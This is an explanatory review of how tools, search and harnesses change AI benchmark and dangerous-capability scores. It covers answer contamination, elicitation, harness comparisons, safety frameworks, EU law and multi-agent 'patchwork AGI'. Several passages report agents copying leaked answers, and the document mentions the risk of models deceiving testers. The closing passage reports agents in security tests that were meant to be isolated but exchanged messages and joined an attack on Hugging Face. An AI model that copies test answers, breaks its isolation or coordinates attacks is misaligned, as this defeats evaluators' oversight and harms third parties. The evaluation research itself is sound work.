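Wang and colleagues measured contamination on six sets of medical questions. They distinguish between finding a page that only looks related to the benchmark, the text of the question, and the question with its answer. Finding the question with its answer made by far the most difference. On MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research had the right answer in 8% of cases just before it found a leak and in 90% just after.

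The effect on the total score was smaller. The paper reports that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, a figure that seems to come from 149 medical questions in HLE. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of contamination. But the other 72 questions may have been easier, and for most of them the only sign of contamination was a suspicious web address in the search results. The agent found an explicit answer to just three. Search raised its correct answers on the whole set from 23 to 37, so the detected answers can explain at most three of the extra 14.

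Contamination was much more common on MedMCQA, which consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. Search raised its score from 72.5% to 87.3%, and without those 507 questions, the score with search is still about 85%. The leaks therefore raised the score, but they probably don't account for most of the improvement. The true number of leaks may be higher, since the detection method missed about a sixth of them on another benchmark.

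A high rate of contamination doesn't always inflate a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it got 97 right without search and 99 with it. Those pages could hardly raise a score that was already so high, but they make the score with search almost useless as evidence of medical reasoning, because we can't tell how often the agent copied the answer.

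Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search, publishing the full record of each search, and restricting access to test questions. Besides guarding against cheating, a closed collection lets agents tested in different months search the same material, which the open web doesn't allow because it changes every day.

### Answering from memory and by searching

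Tools change the meaning of a score most in tests of factual recall. Han and colleagues tested Perplexity's agents with and without search on SimpleQA (the test of obscure facts that the AGI Score uses), HLE, and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). Search more than doubled one agent's score on SimpleQA and roughly tripled its score on HLE, but made almost no difference on GPQA. Han and colleagues conclude that models could already answer most GPQA questions without going online.

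| Condition | What a high score shows | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book recall | The model can recall the facts from its weights | The test questions were in its training data |
| The same questions with search | The system can find the facts and recognise the right ones | It found the test's answers online, or it knew the facts already |
| Reasoning questions with the necessary facts supplied | The model can reason from those facts | It remembered the answer |

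Closed-book recall also tests whether a model can detect gaps in its knowledge and report them instead of inventing an answer. With search, a good system should look up anything it can't answer reliably. Its score then depends partly on the search engine, which could improve without any change to the model.

Models can answer some questions on a search test from memory, which distorts the results just as search distorts a test of memory. BrowseComp is designed to measure how well agents find hard-to-find facts on the web. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that nine models scored between 11% and 44.5% on BrowseComp with search turned off. On LiveBrowseComp, a newer version with recent facts, every model scored below 2% without search. With search on, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, and their ranking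 changed.

Some models had therefore been getting credit on BrowseComp for searching when they could already answer from memory. Banning tools would not have fixed this, because the answers were in the models' weights. A tester can detect the problem by first running the test closed-book, and can then remove the questions that models get right.

### Search and code on laboratory questions

Few studies have tested many recent models with and without tools on the same questions. One exception is *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can draw conclusions that the evidence supports. It has 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, each with images such as microscope pictures or spectra. Han, Zhang and colleagues reran eleven models with their providers' web search and code interpreter, which the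 models could choose whether to use.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (search only) | 54.9% | 56.1% | 58 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 53.8% | 53 | 52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 54.5% | 64 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7% | 52.7% | 113 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 47.0% | 95 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 80 | 38 |
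| Qwen3.8-Max* | 41.8% | 47.8% | 101 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.3% | 48.9% | 127 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.6% | 43.5% | 132 | 77 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash* | 36.6% | 45.5% | 174 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* | 34.9% | 40.8% | 153 | 97 |

\* The last two columns come from a different pair of runs, so they don't match the change in score.

Every model scored higher with tools, but the three best gained less than 1.5 points each, while models that began below 42% gained between 4.9 and 8.9 points. The tools therefore narrowed the differences between models and changed some ranks. GPT-5.5 ranked below Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 without tools but above both with them. Someone choosing a model for a laboratory would want to know the ranking with tools.

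The overall gains were small, but many individual answers changed. With tools, GPT-6 Astra corrected 53 answers and made 52 new mistakes, for a net gain of one. We can't attribute all of these changes to the tools, since a model may give different answers when it takes the same test twice. The researchers had an AI model examine the records of each changed answer, and experts then reviewed its conclusions. Across all eleven models, they attributed 708 of 1,150 corrections and 250 of 681 new mistakes to the tools.

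Looking up facts accounted for almost half of the tool-related corrections, using code to analyse an image for over a third, and calculation for only 4%. New mistakes most often occurred because the model combined its evidence badly, for example by trusting something it had read online over the experiment in front of it. This is a failure of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and a test without search would not have exposed it.

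The rule for tools supports some uses of tools on SEE more clearly than others. Looking up the normal weight of a protein removes an obstacle, because the model still has to interpret the experiment. Using code to measure a peak on a graph is harder to justify. Imprecise image reading was the most common cause of errors without tools, so if the construct includes careful observation, the code does part of the task being tested. But a human scientist would also use software to measure the peak, so a test of practical usefulness should allow it.

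Contamination is a concern because the questions draw on published papers, which an agent might find online. The test also has 67 private questions that contain unpublished data. Averaged over the eleven models, tools raised the score by about 6 points on the private questions and 4 points on the public ones. The 2-point difference means little with so few private questions, but if the gains had come mainly from finding answers online, they should have been much smaller on the unpublished data.

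Other checks raise doubts about what the scores measure. When the researchers removed the images, 28 models together still got 59% as many questions right as with them. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but it seems models can often answer without the images. The comparison between scores with and without tools is also imperfect because some runs used different interfaces. For GPT-5.5, the researchers found another set of results without tools, with 477 correct answers instead of 461. Using that set would reduce the model's gain from 7.6 points to 6.2.

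Counting how often a model uses a tool doesn't show how much the tool helped. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models on five benchmarks. The models could call tools to inspect images, but they often ignored what a tool returned, and a minority of the attempts produced most of the improvement in accuracy. A tester could check whether a tool mattered by changing its output and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

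## Risk assessments and the fully equipped model

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI could help someone break into a power company's network. An attacker would give the AI web search, a terminal and a code interpreter, so a test without them would be a poor measure of the danger. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore usually give the model such tools. They also improve its prompts and harness, and sometimes train it further, to bring out the most it can do. They call this work elicitation.

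### The argument for testing at full strength

A company uses a safety test to decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. If the test overstates the danger, the company may pay for unnecessary safeguards, and some users may lose a harmless service. When the possible harm is severe, understating the danger is usually much worse, because someone may get hurt and a company can't recall weights it has published.

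A test without tools risks that second mistake, because tools are cheap to add later. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to browse the web or running it as an agent. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute (the amount of calculation) used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of around $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. A small criminal group could afford that, though few organisations could have trained GPT-4 itself. Many harnesses require no training at all.

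The argument concludes that a safety test should approach the best performance that anyone with access to the model could achieve. Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h, counting the tools as part of the harness. If A is the set of harnesses that attackers could use, the danger depends on

max S(m, h) over all h in A

The tester can report only the best score among the harnesses they tried. That score is too low if attackers have a better harness, and too high if no attacker could build or afford the one that produced it.

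Picking the best of several scores also biases the result upward. Suppose ten harnesses all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on 45 tasks. If chance affects each harness independently, the best of the ten will score about 61% on average. The tester can correct for this by running the winning harness again on new tasks.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may not represent the same improvement as ten extra points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues make such gains comparable by converting them into training compute. Suppose developers train a model with compute C and it performs at level p. Adding a tool raises its performance to p*. If a model without the tool would need compute C′ to reach p*, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the tool is

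CEG = C′ / C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights. Its makers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering program. Training the underlying model had taken about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of the calculation). GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, yet Toolformer beat it on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. A model without tools would therefore seem to need more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so

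CEG > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

Teaching the model to use the tools took only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original training.

Toolformer's gain from tools varied by task. It beat a model with about seven times its compute at question answering but hardly improved at translation, even though it could call a translation system.

The true gain might also be below 20, despite the "greater than" sign. The definition assumes that developers train every model as efficiently as possible, but Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true of the published models they compared. If GPT-3's training was inefficient, a better-trained model could match Toolformer with less compute.

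The measure doesn't work when the bare model can't do the task at all. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agents, including one that ran chemistry experiments with a robot. The AGI Score's storage tests pose a similar problem. More training compute wouldn't help a model with fixed weights pass them, so there is no C′ to put into the formula.

Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. These figures are dated because they describe GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period. Developers have since begun releasing their own harnesses and can train their models to work well in them, so a plain model with a tool added afterwards is no longer typical. Comparisons between harnesses are more informative about current models.

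### How much harnesses change agents' scores

Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe 21,730 runs with nine models and report that the best harness depends on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, for example, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

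A larger effect appeared soon afterwards on CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. HAL's team ran Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a harness for this benchmark, and published a score of 42%. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked his results and announced them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

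| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The team also corrected grading errors, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. Therefore, only the first 36 points of the increase from 42% to 95% come from the harness.

If this had been a test of a dangerous capability, the published score would have badly understated what users could already do. Claude Code was already a commercial product, so getting the higher score didn't require inventing a new harness. But switching to Claude Code lowered Opus 4.1's score, so always testing with it wouldn't have solved the problem. To explain these results, HAL's team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models,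 may have begun to limit stronger ones.

A comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, fits the second explanation better. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It normally uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a basic agent loop, while Triframe has several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these harnesses with the companies' own products.

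To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

The same model gained 36 points from Claude Code in one comparison and apparently nothing in the other. The two comparisons used different tasks, and Claude Code replaced a different harness in each. ReAct leaves the model mostly free to choose its own approach, while CORE-Agent gives it more specific directions. Running ReAct on CORE-Bench would help show whether Claude Code had improved the model's performance or CORE-Agent had lowered it. METR's author also notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively,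 whereas METR's tests have no user. In these tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work for a user.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five newer models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The harnesses were ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, the gap between scores in the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

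The figure of 28 needs some caution because Starace left out the many Opus runs that a software fault had interrupted in the two more elaborate harnesses. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the study is a warning against assuming that stronger models need less elicitation. Starace had predicted that they would need less before collecting the data, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from the elaborate harnesses than the two smaller Claude models did.

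Starace also describes a study of 33 harnesses in which models' scores changed with the harness but their ranking stayed stable. A stable ranking helps a customer who wants the best model, but it is less useful to a safety team, which needs to know whether one model has passed a fixed threshold.

### When the grader causes the gap

HAL's original results seemed to show that harnesses built for a specific benchmark beat its general-purpose harness. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked the results for an airline customer-service benchmark, where the general harness trailed by 13 points on the 41 tasks that involve the database.

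The benchmark grades a conversation only if the agent calls a certain tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general harness often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. The software graded only 51% of the general harness's conversations and recorded the rest as failures, compared with 98% graded for the specialised harness. When Liu graded the missing conversations, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap with the specialised harness disappeared.

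That increase somewhat overstates the agent's performance. Many tasks only require the agent to look something up, and the benchmark passes it on these tasks whenever the database is unchanged, even if it did nothing. On tasks where the agent had to change a booking, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. HAL's team confirmed the error and added a warning to its site.

Liu's correction doesn't affect the other two benchmarks where HAL compared general and specialised harnesses. The specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on one and 11 of 12 on the other. But the error matters for safety, because a model whose successful run goes ungraded appears unable to do the task. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the software graded.

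The leaderboard's costs have a similar problem. HAL lists Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench runs at $169 in CORE-Agent and $87 in Claude Code, so Claude Code looks much cheaper as well as better. But Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, exactly doubling the cost in 70 of the 134 runs examined. If the $169 is one of the doubled figures, the two harnesses cost about the same.

### Harnesses that don't exist yet

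Nobody can test next year's harnesses, as critics of testing at full strength can point out. But a test with today's best harness still gives a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and that bound is usually higher than the one from testing the bare model.

A company can also leave a safety buffer, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, by applying protections before a model reaches the level of capability that the company considers hazardous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose. A tester who had looked only at METR's comparison would have thought almost no buffer was necessary, while one who had looked only at CORE-Bench would have thought it should be at least 36 points. There is no particular reason to expect either number to predict how much future harnesses will affect scores on, say, a test of hacking.

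Repeated testing reduces the need to guess. A sample safety framework that METR (2025) based on the EU's Code of Practice combines strong elicitation with safety margins and specifies events that trigger a new evaluation. A new harness could reasonably be one of those events, even if the weights haven't changed. METR already considers more than the weights in its own risk assessments. It judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models partly because there had been no risk-critical changes to the model's affordances, meaning what it can access and act on.

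Retesting is most useful when the developer controls access, since it can then add safeguards or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, a worrying result a year later comes too late for either. This is a good reason for a larger safety margin before an open release.

### Elicitation beyond what users do

The opposite objection is that testing the fully equipped model exaggerates ordinary risk. Most chatbot users don't build harnesses, and some methods take a lot of computing. LATS, an agent that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at programming but used about 80 times as much computing per problem. A capability that takes a team of engineers a month to elicit is also weak evidence of what a casual user could do.

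The objection holds for ordinary risk, so a company shouldn't present its highest score as typical performance. But the highest score is still useful for estimating the risk from rare, skilled attackers. If one user in a million is a skilled attacker, the typical user's results are poor evidence of what that attacker could achieve.

The best reply is to fit the elicitation to the person the tester is worried about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one concerns well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. An expensive custom harness would be realistic in a test for the higher threshold but not for the lower one. The policy also has a threshold for automating AI research,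 which a model could meet by replacing the company's researchers at no more than about five times their cost. A harness that did their work at a hundred times the cost wouldn't meet that condition.

Evaluators can also overstate a capability by excusing too many failures. METR rescored correct answers that its software had rejected over stray spaces, and few people would object. But a tester who excuses every failure as a technical problem will give the model a perfect score. METR warns in its evaluation guide that capability estimates may be too high if testers treat real failures as spurious. In an evaluation protocol, METR (2024) likewise tries to avoid being overly conservative. A tester could decide in advance which failures to excuse, and have someone who doesn't know the model's score apply the rule.

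### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under their policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all consider more than a bare model's answers, but they use different starting points.

The thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, mostly concern what "AI systems" can do, although the test for automated research refers to "our models". The table of thresholds doesn't prescribe a harness or a set of tools. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. For weapons, this argument has to cover both misuse through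 the company's products and theft of the weights.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about elicitation. It calls for tests that approximate everything the adversary in the company's threat model could extract from a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they may also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could. The framework treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because elicitation keeps improving.

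In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to give the model suitable scaffolding and other additions so that its evaluations also cover the systems that people will probably build.

The last two approaches can lead to different tests. A test based on the adversary should include a harness that only a few expert hackers would build, but a tester who considers only likely systems might leave it out. For severe misuse, OpenAI's wording is the safer guide. For accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, testing the likely system is better, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone trying to cause it.

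### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates models and systems separately. An AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. Much like the Singapore Consensus, the Act's preamble states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT is therefore a system built around a general-purpose model, GPT.

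The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of models with systemic risk. It ties this risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

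This presumption depends on the model's training and ignores its tools. If one company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 20, the combination might perform on some tasks like a bare model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is twice the threshold, but the model's training compute would still be well below the threshold. The Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the model's access to tools is one of the criteria it must consider.

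The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, is voluntary. Providers may follow it to show that they meet their legal duties, or they may show this in another way. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

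Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule. The methods must reduce the risk that testers miss a capability or that the model deceives them. They must also match both what potential attackers could do and how the provider expects people to use the model. Examples include training the model further and changing its scaffolding, tools, prompts or the amount of computing it uses to answer.

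The legal duty thus belongs to the model's provider, but the provider has to test the model with the kinds of tools and harnesses that others may add. This is sensible because a company that builds a small product on someone else's model usually can't test for biological weapons risks. The provider can't test every product, but it can test a few strong harnesses to find out roughly what the products might be capable of.

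### What a test without tools adds

People who download an open model's weights, or steal weights from a company, may not have the developer's servers, data stores or monitoring. They can attach their own harness and train the model not to refuse. Theft is therefore a strong reason to guard the weights, but it doesn't show that a test without tools is the right measure of the danger, because the thief will use tools too.

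The bare-model test is mainly useful for showing whether a dangerous ability comes from the model itself or from its tools. Suppose a model can describe how to make a toxin only when it has web search. Turning search off would then make the company's own product safer, though it wouldn't affect a stolen copy. If the model can give the same description from its weights, turning search off does very little, and the company needs some other protection. A tester who only has the model's score with tools can't tell these cases apart.

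The test can also reveal a weakness that limits every system built on the model. Suppose an attack has two steps. The AI must find a flaw in some software, and then judge from ambiguous signs whether the defenders have noticed. If the bare model succeeds at the first step with probability 0.2 and at the second with probability 0.3, and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

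0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

A perfect scanning tool raises the first probability to 1, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.3, which is the most that better scanning can achieve. The model's weak judgement limits every attack of this kind until someone finds another way to supply that judgement.

A company might cite such a weakness as evidence that its model is safe. That is reasonable only if no available tool removes the weakness.

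### When a tool removes the limit

A tool is most likely to remove a limit when it does the whole missing task and the model can easily tell when to use it. A calculator does this for long multiplication, and a text file can do it for some kinds of memory. An agent that spends three weeks inside a network needs to keep passwords, addresses and a list of what it has tried. It can write all of these down, so its zero for long-term storage on the AGI Score would be very weak evidence that it is safe.

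Giving a model the right tool doesn't always improve its performance much. Toolformer had a translation system and still barely improved at translation. METR gave Opus 4.5 a task in which it could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs in Claude Code, the tool worked, but the model used up most of its queries with an automated script and didn't print the results, so those queries gave it no information.

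Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes, and a harness can catch some of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on two benchmarks had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Across three benchmarks, agents that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and the tasks where agents recovered may have been easier, but it suggests that a safety test should let the agent see its errors and try again, as an attacker would.

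Some abilities are harder to hand over to a tool. An agent may have complete notes on a network and still not recognise that an unusual login page is a trap. Codex had similar trouble with the "gotchas" in LongMemEval-V2, even when the testers gave it the right records.

A tester can investigate a limit in the same way, by giving the system the ideal output of the missing tool. If the agent's attack succeeds once it has a correct list of software flaws, the model's inability to find flaws offers protection only until a good scanner is available. If the attack still fails, something else is stopping it, and the tester should try other harnesses before concluding that the model is the cause.

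## Deployed products and groups of agents

A model with the best available tools is only part of what a company sells. The product also has permissions, which determine what the system can read, change or spend, and safeguards, such as filters or a rule that a person must approve risky actions. It also has particular users in a particular setting. Suppose two banks buy the same coding agent. One lets it suggest changes for an engineer to approve, and the other lets it edit the live payment system overnight. The agent would get the same score on a laboratory test in both cases, but a mistake that wastes an hour at the first bank could cost the second bank millions.

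One agent may also be too small a unit to assess. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a research project and creates other agents to search in parallel. The customer sees one product, although many agents contribute to each answer. When agents from different companies exchange work, no single company has the whole system to test.

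### Is safety a property of a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered until someone specifies how and where people will use the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project is overdue and ask them to open an attachment. The text looks like any other work email, and the model never sees the attachment, which is the harmful part. Developers therefore can't make a model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse to write emails at all.

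Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

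This is a good argument against relying on a model to refuse harmful requests, but a weaker one against testing models. A tester can still find out how much a model could help an attacker, even if the model lacks the context. If the model can't find serious software flaws with any available harness, a buyer can't easily turn it into a tool for finding them. If it can, the tester knows which defences to strengthen, even without knowing who will attack.

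Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They want red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to give early warning of what real attackers will soon be able to do. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level. The same seems true of tests. A model test covers a component that many products share. A product test can go out of date as soon as the company changes a permission, but it is the only one that can show whether the safeguards work.

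### General ability from narrow services

General ability might appear in a collection of products that work together before it appears in any one of them. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) calls such a collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program fits this description, but an agent that pursues an open-ended goal for years does not.

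In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". The collection of services is general because it is comprehensive, and it can stay comprehensive because its services include AI research. For example, if no existing service can read Ottoman tax records, but the existing services can build one that does on request, the collection can handle the task. A tester who graded each service separately would find only narrow programs.

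In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) thinks such services could be safer and easier to control than general-purpose agents, but worries that people will misuse them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to networks of AI agents. It uses the term "patchwork AGI" for a group of agents that has general intelligence although no member is an AGI on its own. In its example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A plans the work and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results. According to the paper, the group can analyse finances although none of its members can.

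They expect economics to favour such groups. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to a suitable one. General ability could then grow gradually, or jump when somebody introduces a better way of dividing the work, and in either case people might not notice at first.

### What the agents must be able to do

A patchwork needs agents with different skills, which may come from their training, tools or harnesses. The agents also need to find and understand one another, so Tomašev and colleagues think shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, may matter as much as the agents' own skills. Something must also divide up the work. A central coordinator could do this, or the agents could arrange it among themselves, for instance by buying services from one another. Connecting the agents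 also has to be cheap, or the network will stay sparse.

The financial example meets these conditions, but it doesn't show that the job needs a group. If an engineer gave agent A the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter, it might write the report alone. In the example, agent A lacks this ability only because the designer gave those tools to other agents.

Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a network of agents as a patchwork AGI when it routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general. A tester who applies this criterion should give the best single agent all the group's tools before deciding that the agent can't do a task alone.

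The network may also include people. The authors would still count it, in a weaker sense, if it set the goals and coordinated the work itself and gave people only narrow or physical tasks.

### Does coordination add abilities or only scale?

A group of agents adds scale if it does more of what one agent could do with the same total resources. It adds an ability if it can do something that agent could not. Many experiments can't be used to distinguish the two because they compare a group with one agent that answers once and so uses far less computation.

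*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for fairer comparisons. A group of agents gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. If the group fails to beat a baseline that used the same or fewer resources, the comparison rules out a gain. The baseline can take several independent samples or think for longer, but no attempt can use another's output.

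In one of the paper's studies, five copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, this debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a simple vote among the five original answers. Across nine studies, groups beat a single quick answer in 123 paired comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline could also take several samples.

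The paper also works out how many samples a fair baseline should have. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads only the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 20. The debate should therefore compete with 20 independent answers.

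A theorem in the same paper explains when communication can add information. Let Y be the correct answer, X_shared the evidence that every agent sees, and X_1 to X_K the evidence that each agent sees alone. If

I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

then the private evidence reveals nothing about Y beyond what the shared evidence does, and no conversation can add information about it. Discussion may still help an imperfect model use what it has, but extra thinking may do the same. Private evidence can make a group essential. Suppose three agents each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and must say whether the number of 1s is odd. Two of the bits together give no clue, but all three give the answer.

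Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and groups of agents the same budget of thinking tokens for questions that take several steps to answer. They report that single agents matched or beat the groups. Their theoretical argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. They expect groups to become competitive when it doesn't, so the result may not extend to jobs with very long histories.

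Whether groups of agents help also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a 9.2% improvement in web navigation when agents coordinated without a central leader, but every type of group did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent already scored above 45%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that context windows also limit groups, because they restrict how many messages each agent can take in.

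Agents that each hold part of the evidence can fail at a decision that one agent with all of it gets right. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

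Groups do better when they can divide a search. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and coordinate through a shared forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (9.9 per million), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million (3.2 per million). But about half of the group's flaws were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The group's advantage may have come largely from its freedom to choose where to look.

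Tomašev and colleagues see copies of one model as an advantage because they are less likely to work against one another, but copies may also be so similar that they make the same mistakes. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. If three agents are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. A patchwork of different models may therefore gain more abilities than a group of copies, though it may be harder to coordinate.

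These results suggest that groups of agents currently gain much of their advantage from scale. That matters to an engineer choosing between one agent and ten, but it does little to reduce concern in a risk assessment. If a job divides neatly, a thousand agents can finish in a day what would take one agent almost three years, perhaps before defenders notice. A risk assessor needs to know what a group could do with an attacker's budget, even if one agent could eventually do the same.

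### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests attacked the data-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

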